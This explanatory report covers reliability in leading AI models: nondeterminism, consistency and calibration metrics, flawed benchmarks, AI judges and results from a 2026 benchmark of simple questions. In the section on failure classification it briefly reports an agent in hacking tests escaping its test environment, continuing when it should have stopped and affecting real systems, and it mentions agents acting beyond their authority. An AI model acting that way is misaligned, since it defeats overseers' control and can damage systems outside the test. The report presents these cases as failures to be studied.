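# Recurring Reliability Failures in Leading AI Models and the Case for Testing Before Release

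## What is a reliability failure, and when is it systematic?

An international standard defines reliability as the ability of a thing to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, applies this definition to AI systems. A reliability failure is any occasion when a system falls short of it, such as when it gives a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right, or approves one customer's refund and refuses the next customer's identical claim. Leading AI models solve very hard problems but still have such failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test made of questions that people find easy, includes elementary tasks that models from several companies fail.

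This report covers foundation models, which are large models that a company trains on broad data and that many others then adapt to their own uses. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes language models, models that handle both text and images, and models that generate pictures or video. It lists law, medicine, education and finance among the fields that use them. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all run on foundation models.

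Most of what the public hears about these models comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring procedure, and the headline score is usually the share of tasks the model got right, often from a single attempt (a run) at each. Some benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools, such as a browser or a database, to carry out a task in several steps. An agent can take a wrong action, such as making an incorrect payment, as well as write something wrong.

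### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should produce the same text every time.

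In practice, a model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which an open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

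The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is, so one person's answer depends very slightly on how many other people are using the service. When two tokens are almost tied, this small difference is enough to change which one the model picks. With code that kept the order of addition the same, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though in a speed test on a smaller model the best fixed-order version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

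A business that rents a model over the internet cannot install such a fix, and it may not be able to set the temperature either. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of what it is withdrawing, the October 2026 version of the company's programming interface no longer accepts a temperature. Whoever builds on the model therefore has to expect some variation and find out how much there is. Variation becomes a failure when some of the answers are wrong. The two answers about Feynman are not a failure, because Queens is in New York City and both are true.

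### Two models that are each right 90% of the time

Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how dependably it does it. In a made-up example, Model A and Model B each score 90 on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Model A fails the same ten tasks on every run, while Model B can do all of the tasks but fails each one one time in ten. Researchers would have to run the benchmark more than once to see this difference.

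Running each task five times shows the difference between the two models. Model A solves 90 tasks all five times and never solves the other ten. Model B, which has a 90% chance of solving any task on a given run, solves about 59 tasks all five times (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and practically every task at least once. Researchers write pass^k for the probability that all of k runs succeed and pass@k for the probability that at least one does. Model A scores 90% on both pass^5 and pass@5. Model B scores about 59% on pass^5 and above 99.99% on pass@5, so it is more capable than Model A but less reliable.

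Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that when failures are fixed and identifiable, developers can make targeted repairs and use the model safely behind guardrails. If the ten tasks Model A fails all involve currency conversion, a product builder can send currency questions to a calculator or a person and leave the rest to the model, which gets them right every time. Model B is equally likely to fail on any task, so either someone checks all of its work or customers must accept one failure in ten. That failure rate may be tolerable in an assistant whose suggestions a person reviews, but it is much less so in a system that acts alone.

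The word "identifiable" matters here because if Model A's ten failures have nothing in common, the builder knows them only as ten items on a test and will not recognise the eleventh when a customer brings it. Repetition does not help Model A, but running Model B three times and taking the majority answer gives the right answer about 97% of the time, provided the errors are independent. This triples the cost, and it does not help once an agent has already deleted a file.

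Real models are mixtures of A and B. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a study of agents, sorts cases by whether repeated runs always succeed, always fail or have mixed results. It treats constant failure as a sign of missing capability and mixed results as a sign of unreliability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) varies the wording instead, and compares how many questions a model gets right in at least one phrasing with how many it gets right in all of them. Single-prompt accuracy fell between these two figures across the models tested, so a benchmark score alone does not show how much a model's results depend on wording.

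Model A's failure rate is 10% only for people whose work resembles the benchmark. It will seem flawless to someone who never converts currency and useless to a currency desk. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability belongs to a model together with a pattern of use, which engineers call the operational profile. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked nine of the easier questions for every harder one would get about 87% right answers, and a user with the reverse mix would get about 59%.

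### Three meanings of "systematic"

Engineers defined systematic failure long before language models existed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines it as one that "consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use". Under the IEC's safety standard, as reproduced in Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), such a failure has a definite cause that only a change in the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can remove. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* contrasts this with random hardware failure, in which a part degrades and fails at an unpredictable time. Replacing a worn part fixes a random hardware failure, but it doesn't fix a design flaw because the new part has the same flaw.

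Software does not wear out, so its failures are classed as systematic. Language models fit this scheme awkwardly because sampling can make a fixed flaw cause a failure in only four runs out of ten. It seems reasonable to relax "consistently" a little and count a failure as systematic if its rate is clearly higher under a describable condition.

In discussions of AI the word covers three different findings, and each needs its own evidence.

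Sometimes "systematic" means that one model keeps failing the same task. The evidence comes from running that task repeatedly with nothing else changed. One failed run shows little, because Model B would fail a tenth of the time. Five failures in five runs would happen to Model B on one task in 100,000, so that result points to a fixed cause but does not identify it. The IEC entry also includes a note that not all reproducible failures are systematic.

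Sometimes "systematic" means that failure follows a condition, such as a particular prompt format or a very long document. To show this, researchers change the condition while keeping the task the same, and preferably repeat the comparison on tasks they didn't use to find the pattern. Zhao reports one such experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model from Meta, whose accuracy moved by as much as 76 percentage points when researchers changed the format of the prompt but not its meaning. The experiment does not show how often real users hit the bad formats. Still, this sense of "systematic" is the closest to the engineers' definition and the most useful to builders, because they can guard against a condition they can describe.

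Sometimes "systematic" means that models from different makers share the failure. This is the easiest claim to make on weak evidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cluster at similar levels of reliability, but equally reliable models can fail on entirely different tasks. Showing a shared failure requires comparing several models' answers to the same items. If two models each fail a tenth of tasks independently, both will fail on about 1% of them, so an overlap well above that means their errors are correlated. The correlation may still come from the test, because some tasks are harder for every model and some answer keys are wrong, which causes all the models that answer correctly to be marked as failing. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors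 in the other 24.

### What counts as validation

Validation means showing, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application", according to a definition that NIST takes from another international standard. The intended use therefore has to be defined first. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask for a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and measured results for the exact configuration to be deployed. Whether a refusal to answer counts as a failure also has to be decided beforehand. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when the system detects a gap in its evidence and passes the case to a person, but a support desk that has promised instant answers might not.

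Zhao gives an example of a possible requirement. A company accepts a billing assistant only if the company is 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations about disputed bills. If the test conversations are independent and typical of real ones, 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough, because a system that failed seriously in 2.5% of conversations would have less than a 5% chance of such a streak. If one serious failure occurred during testing, the company would need more than 119 conversations.

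Capability benchmarking instead measures how a model does on chosen tasks, which are often hard. Hard tasks help find faults, but they are a poor guide to how often users will meet them. The classic evidence, which Zhao retells, is Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running, on average. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every fifty years, while fixing a single fault that strikes every five years would prevent ten times as many. Fixing many bugs is therefore weak evidence that a product has become dependable.

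Monitoring tracks a system's behavior after release. The engineering consortium MLCommons distinguishes it from work during development and from the testing that determines whether a system is deployed. MLCommons has chosen to start with this pre-deployment testing because it sees it as the most concrete opportunity for change. Monitoring can detect changes in use that testers did not foresee, but by then real users are encountering the failures. Security testing checks whether an attacker can make the system break a rule, while validation for ordinary use checks whether the system follows the rule when nobody is trying to break it. MLCommons wants every rule tested both ways, because an ordinary request can also lead to a privacy breach if the breach would give the user a better result.

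The maker of a model and the organisation that builds a product on it, often called the deployer, both need to validate what they build. The maker can test the model on general tasks but does not know what every customer will do with it. The deployer adds instructions, documents, tools and filters, and the resulting product can fail even when the model behaves normally. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician then follows. No single component appears to have broken, and the maker's tests could not have covered this failure.

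Deployers also need to repeat their tests when a model is replaced, because evidence about the old configuration may not hold for the new one. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, which gave them 60 days to move to another model. It advises developers to test their applications on the replacement well before a model's retirement date.

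### What AI researchers took from aviation and nuclear engineering

Rabanser and colleagues reviewed standards from several industries where failures can kill people, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that these industries divide reliability into the same four concerns, under different names, rather than reducing it to one number. First, behaviour should be repeatable. Flight-critical software has to be deterministic, and a reactor's safety systems have to trigger the same way each time within tight limits. Second, performance should degrade gracefully under stress, so manufacturers test aircraft equipment against extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning. Third, the system's limits should be known. Nuclear analysts model the ways a plant can fail and assign a probability to each, and many safety systems switch to a reduced "safe mode" when uncertainty grows too large.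 Fourth, harm should be bounded, with the worst failures the rarest. Aviation certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

For AI agents, these became consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means only how severe the failures are. High capability doesn't guarantee any of the four, and a modest system can do well on all of them within its range. A high score is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent but not very useful.

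Researchers disagree about how far the older reliability standards can be applied to AI. Those standards assume an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues hold that AI agents do not yet have any of these, and they offer their measures as a working substitute until the field does. Zhao is more optimistic, arguing that all three can be specified for a particular service and a particular group of users, though the statistics become much harder. Zhao's approach looks workable for a billing assistant that cannot change the accounts. But nobody can yet list the demands a general agent on the open web will face, let alone say how often each will come up.

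## How are reliability failures classified and measured?

Researchers classify reliability failures by the property the system lacked, such as consistency, or by the part of the system that broke. One well-known case has been classified both ways. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket to a family funeral and claim the bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues treat the case as a failure of predictability, because the chatbot gave no sign that its answer might be wrong. Pan and colleagues treat it as a component failure, their category for faults in the model, its data or the software that looks things up.

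Both descriptions are reasonable and suit different people. A company considering a chatbot can test its consistency from outside by asking the same question many times. An engineer who finds the broken part knows what to repair, but finding it usually takes access to logs and code.

### Which part of the system broke?

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen ways an application built on a language model can fail and sorts them into three groups. Reasoning failures arise inside the model even when the prompt is fine, for example when an agent repeats the same step forever. Input and context failures start before the model writes anything, such as when the request is ambiguous, two instructions conflict, or an early instruction has dropped out of a long conversation. System and operational failures arise in the surrounding software, such as a call to a tool that does not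 exist, or a switch to a cheaper model that lowers the quality of the answers without setting off an alert.

Vinay compiled the list from earlier research and did not count how often each failure happens. The list's most useful point is that teams often misdiagnose failures, blaming the model's reasoning when the request was vague or calling the model unreliable when their own instructions contradict each other.

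In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 705 failures by symptom and cause. They started from 5,302 issues, posted before 23 April 2025 on the official GitHub pages of three families of open models (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen), and kept those that described a confirmed failure. Two people labelled each failure independently. The program crashed in 431 cases (61%) and ran but produced wrong or garbled output in 239 (34%). In the rest, it hung or ran too slowly. The most common cause was the environment in which the model ran, with 320 cases (45%), mostly because pieces of software or hardware were incompatible. About a quarter of the failures came from users' settings and mistakes in calling the software, and 14% came from bugs in the code.

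The same cause can produce different symptoms. An incompatible library caused a crash in one case, a hang in another and a very slow system in a third. Symptoms still give some clue to the cause. More than half of the crashes came from the environment. Bugs in the tokenizer and related code, which turn text into tokens and mark where each speaker's turn begins, caused 17% of the wrong outputs but only 2% of the crashes.

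These percentages describe what people reported, so they are not failure rates. People who run an open model on their own machines face installation problems that ChatGPT users do not. People report crashes, but they cannot report a fluent wrong answer they did not notice. Nobody recorded how many runs succeeded. Pan and colleagues, whose incident records also lack this count, use the records only to list causes, not to calculate rates.

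Their own scheme has four levels. The lowest is component failures. The second is failures of the operating loop, in which an agent picks the wrong tool or retries without limit. The third is failures of conduct, in which an agent does something it had no authority to do. The highest is failures of networks and governance, which include agents passing errors to one another and organisations supervising them badly. One incident can involve all four. In some recent tests of hacking skills, an agent found a way out of its test environment, carried on when it should have stopped, affected real systems, and exposed weak supervision of the test. A count of failures by part therefore depends partly on which level the person counting chooses. Measures of a property avoid this problem because anyone with results from enough runs can calculate them.

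### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model attempts a question n times and succeeds c times. The obvious estimate of pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed, is (c/n)^k, but on average this comes out too high. Researchers instead work out what would happen if they drew k of the n runs at random without putting any back:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

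Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and it is 0 when k is larger than n.

*Humanity's First Exam* uses six runs per question and sets k to 4. If a model answers a question correctly in five of the six runs, its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four runs from six. Each includes a success because only one run failed, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising pass@1 to the fourth power would instead give 48%.

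An estimate for one question is crude. With six runs, pass^4 can only be 0%, 7%, 33% or 100%, and a model with a pass@4 of 100% could still fail four times in a row. The figures become informative once researchers average them over hundreds of questions.

The same benchmark groups its questions into families of four close variants, which might differ in the names in a problem or the layout of a picture. Its strictest score, family pass^4, multiplies the four variants' pass^4 scores to estimate the chance that 16 runs all succeed. A model that succeeded on five out of six runs of every variant would score about 1%. A model that succeeded on 99% of runs, independently each time, would score only about 85% (0.99¹⁶). A low family score can come from quite a low error rate per run, so readers need both figures to judge a model.

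### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by running each task several times and finding its success rate, p. Each task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half the runs succeed. The overall score is the average across tasks.

Two agents that are both 80% accurate can differ in consistency. If one always fails the same fifth of its tasks and always passes the rest, p is either 0 or 1 for every task and its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds on every task 80% of the time, its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The score is designed to exclude accuracy, so an agent that failed every task every time would also get a 1.

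The erratic agent would score 0.36 only if the researchers knew each p exactly. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and with so few runs, chance alone makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. The erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each task would average 0.2 instead of 0. Multiplying a five-run score by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 corrects for this. The researchers also set the temperature to 0 for every model that supported this, so their scores may be too favourable for agents that people run at higher temperatures.

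Agents can also reach the same result by different routes, which makes their work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues compare how often each type of action appears in two runs, and how similar the order of the actions is. To compare order, they count the changes needed to turn one list of actions into the other and divide by the length of the longer list. If an agent searches, reads, edits and tests on one run, and searches, edits, reads and tests on the next, the mix of actions is identical and scores 1. Turning one order into the other takes two changes in a list of four, so the order scores 0.5.

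A final measure covers how consistent cost is across runs. It divides the standard deviation of the cost by the average cost, then applies a negative exponential so that constant costs score 1. A task that costs $1 on average with a standard deviation of 50 cents scores e^(−0.5), about 0.61. The full calculation averages this over several resources, such as time and money.

The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, the routes the agent takes and the resources it uses, so two thirds of the score does not depend on whether the agent gets the same result each time. A team that only cares about results should look at outcome consistency on its own. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out route consistency where flexibility is useful.

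### Robustness

A robustness score divides an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, and caps the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this for three kinds of change:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
- **Environment.** The researchers changed the format of the data and tools without changing their meaning, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM", for example.
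- **Faults.** They made some of the agent's tool calls fail, for example by timing out.

The fault test is milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. The researchers' program selects 20% of calls for a fault, but in the published code it then retries each of these calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the selected calls (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls, still fail after that. An agent could therefore do well on this measure without being good at handling faults.

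A ratio of two accuracies can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the agent still scores a perfect 1 even though twenty results changed. The method in *Same Question, Different Answers* would reveal these changes because it follows each question through all its wordings.

### Confidence

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They chose this method because it is available to anyone who uses a commercial model. They then used three measures to compare the ratings with the results.

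Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from the actual success rate. Researchers sort tasks into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more tasks. If an agent states 90% confidence on each of the 100 tasks in a bin and gets 55 right, the gap for that bin is 0.35.

Discrimination shows whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means the ratings separate successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

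The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a lower score is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the Brier score and calibration error from 1 so that higher is better on all their measures.

Suppose Agent C and Agent D each get 80 out of 100 tasks right. Agent C reports 80% confidence on every task. Agent D reports 95% confidence on the tasks it gets right and 30% on the tasks it gets wrong.

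| Measure | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a team decide which answers to check. With Agent D, the team could send every answer rated below 50% to a person and catch all 20 failures.

The Brier score reflects both qualities, and Rabanser and colleagues use it alone as their overall measure of predictability. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning an agent gets the best expected score by stating its honest estimate. But the score depends on accuracy. An agent that is right half the time and always says 50% scores 0.25, while one that is right 99% of the time and always says 99% scores 0.01, though neither can pick out its own failures. Rabanser and colleagues intended their measures to be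 independent of accuracy, but improvement in this one may partly come from models getting more answers right.

### Severity

To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues have a model read the record of each task and look for broken rules, such as charging the wrong amount or failing to check a caller's identity. Each task with a violation gets a weight for its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is

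1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those tasks).

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 tasks out of 100, with nine minor slips and one serious violation, such as deleting a customer database. The average weight is 0.325, so the safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.325, or 0.9675. An agent with 13 minor slips and no serious violations gets the same score, but few companies would consider the two equally safe.

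Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. An agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average. They recommend treating safety as a hard limit, so that good scores elsewhere cannot make up for poor safety. The example above suggests that teams should also examine the worst violations individually.

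The weights also involve judgement. The instructions to the model describe exposing personal data as "high" severity, at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, but the researchers count the same range as medium when they convert the ratings into weights.

### When the test is wrong

All these measures assume that the test marks answers correctly. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen popular benchmarks. From the fourteen text-only benchmarks, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions (10%) as badly written and corrected the answers to 26 more. From the one that uses images, they removed 352 of 600. In one maths problem, there were 14 bags of cookies, the question was how many bags there were, and the answer key gave 2. Another problem was inconsistent, with ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end.

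To find these errors, the researchers gave every question to several leading models and had people inspect the questions that at least one model got wrong. This saves a lot of work, but it misses any bad question on which all the models' answers match the key, so the count is a minimum. The method is also more likely to catch errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them.

On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from bad questions or wrong answer keys. This matters less for comparing a model that scores 40% with one that scores 60%. But if a model scores 95% and about 5% of the questions are faulty, nobody can tell whether it is perfectly reliable or still makes real mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues found that the remaining errors were often a mixture of faulty questions and real mistakes. They propose "platinum" benchmarks, which people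 have cleaned carefully enough that a model could score 100%.

Tests for agents have similar problems. In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark mentioned earlier, a program grades each task by checking whether the database ends up in the right state. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 sound tasks, accuracy was much higher on the sound ones and calibration was better too. The better calibration makes sense because an agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong key looks overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent that gives the same right answer every time is marked wrong every time if the key is wrong, which still counts as consistent.

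A test can also pass an agent that failed the task. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic grading, examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 24 of τ²-bench's airline tasks, the correct solution makes no change to the database, so the grader cannot distinguish an agent that handled the request properly from one that did nothing.

The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which AI companies competed for more than a year. A model has to fix a problem in existing code, and hidden tests check the result. Three software developers had screened each problem. Epoch AI is a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself. Its page *SWE-bench Verified* cites the organisation's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

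The true figure was probably higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details the problem never mentioned, such as a function with the exact name "get_annotation". Others checked for features nobody had asked for. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models' failures were the benchmark's fault, but these two examples are easy to check.

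The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model found them difficult. That is about 82 flawed problems, so at least about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9%. Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

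OpenAI's audit looked mainly for tests that reject good solutions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for tests that accept bad ones by asking four maintainers of the original software to review solutions written by AI. It found that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the solutions that passed the tests. Maintainers sometimes reject working code because of its style, so some of these solutions may have been correct.

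How researchers run a benchmark also affects the results. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its computers. In February 2026, it upgraded its software and let models process more text. The models it retested then scored significantly higher, so the earlier set-up had caused some of their failures.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and The Decoder reported that the company had withdrawn its endorsement. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that leaderboards be published only with an audit trail that includes the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. The second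 score would be especially useful for measuring reliability because it would show how many of a model's remaining failures are real.

### How do researchers check an AI judge?

A program can check a number or the state of a database, but it cannot easily check whether an agent was honest with a customer. Researchers often use an AI judge for that kind of check, which is a model that grades other models' output. The judge can also make mistakes, so researchers need to check its grades against something else.

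*Humanity's First Exam* uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge and gives it a reference answer or marking guide for every question. The researchers then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers the judge had marked wrong. It flagged only 3% as possibly correct or defensible, so the judge seems to have rejected few good answers. This review did not cover answers the judge had accepted, so it does not show how many of those were wrong.

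Comparing two graders is harder than it looks because they can agree often by chance. If 86% of runs are successful, a judge that passes everything will be right 86% of the time without catching a single failure. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept its usual proportion of passes and fails but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

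*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) compares an AI judge with a program on 99 conversations from the retail part of τ²-bench. They agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.09. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. The judge and the program may have measured different aspects of the conversations, but a team could not safely replace one with the other.

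In one part of *Humanity's First Exam*, two AI judges sorted failures by cause. They agreed 84% of the time, only ten percentage points more than in the case above, but kappa was 0.81. With many causes to choose from, two judges would rarely pick the same one by chance. The researchers checked some labels by hand but did not have people label the full set, so both judges may have made the same mistakes. The people who labelled failures for Yu and colleagues had a kappa above 0.92.

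Another way to check a judge is to give it work that contains known errors, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) did in *Verifying the Verifiers* with research papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and eighteen months later the best model found 99%. Results for an old judge may therefore be a poor guide to a new one. A team also needs to know how many of a judge's objections are valid, since a judge that objected to every sentence would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured this separately, but with an earlier model than the one that reached 99%.

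### Error bars for related questions

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks a model might face, and error bars show how much a score might change with a different sample. The simplest formulas assume that every question provides independent information. This assumption is often wrong because benchmarks often include variants of the same question, which take less work to write than new questions. *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

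How much this matters depends on the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the results within a family are. The benchmark has 544 independent questions if the correlation is 0, but effectively only 136 if it is 1, because a model then gets all four variants in a family right or all four wrong. For families of four, the variance of the average score is multiplied by 1 + 3 × the correlation. Among the twelve best models, the correlation was between 0.09 and 0.20, which makes the variance 1.27 to 1.60 times as large. The 544 questions are then equivalent to about 340 to 430 independent ones, and the error bars should be 13% to 26% wider than the simple formula gives.

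The researchers allow for this with a clustered bootstrap. They draw 136 families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the score for the families drawn and repeat the process many times. The error bar covers the middle 95% of these scores. Because whole families stay together, four related successes never count as four separate pieces of evidence. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests whether agents cause unwanted side effects, uses the same approach, resampling the 47 templates used to make its 201 tasks.

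The bootstrap fails when a model gets everything right, because every resampled set also scores 100% and the error bar shrinks to zero. In those cases *Humanity's First Exam* uses the Wilson interval instead. With this method, a perfect score on 136 families is still compatible with a true rate as low as 97.3%.

Repeated runs of the same task are related too. Five runs of each of the 26 sound τ-bench tasks produce 130 results, but if an agent is perfectly consistent, the last four runs of each task add no information about its accuracy. For such an agent at 80% accuracy, the 95% error bar should be about ±15 percentage points, but treating the results as 130 separate tasks would give ±7. Readers also need to check what an error bar represents, since those in Rabanser and colleagues' charts show one standard error, about half the width of a 95% interval.

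Comparing two versions of a system can be more precise than measuring either one alone. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately damaged an agent, for example by removing one of its tools, and tried to detect the drop in its score. They resampled the tasks while keeping both agents' results on each task paired. A task that is hard for both versions has little effect on the difference between them, so this method can detect a drop that would be too small to distinguish using the error bars of two separate scores.

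## How often do leading models fail simple questions?

The five best AI models are wrong on 2% to 4% of attempts at simple questions that researchers chose because models had failed them. This figure comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google released on 24 November 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign with letters in several colours, and the model must name the colour of the third letter in each word.

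### How the researchers chose the questions

The researchers began with popular posts on X and Reddit that showed new models making elementary mistakes. From these and other sources they put together 500 trial questions, which they sorted into 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, putting a list in order and reading a chart. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each skill. A seed had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four runs. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They ended up with 321 seeds.

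Next they wrote four variants of each seed. The variants kept the same kind of task but could have a different right answer. Each one also had to make at least one model fail, this time from a panel of seven. The researchers could not write four such variants for six of the seeds, which left 315 families.

Four people then tried each seed with pen and paper, without a calculator, a search engine or copy and paste. They were right 80.3% of the time and typically took a minute and a half. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed. An audit removed another 115, mostly because a question was ambiguous, the answer key was wrong or a variant had changed the task. Finally, the researchers cut one variant from each of the 136 remaining families, leaving a seed and three variants. Seventy-nine families include images and 57 are text only.

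### Sixteen right answers in a row

Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered each of the 544 prompts six times, without tools and with their reasoning set to the highest level tested. The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of individual runs. On the benchmark's strictest score, which requires all 16 runs in a family to succeed, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

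| Model | One run | All four runs of one prompt | All 16 runs in a family | 16 runs if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
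| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Small error rates add up quickly over 16 runs. A model with a 97% chance of success on each run, independent of the others, would succeed on all 16 about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The last column of the table repeats this calculation with each model's own accuracy. Every model succeeds on all 16 runs much more often than the calculation predicts.

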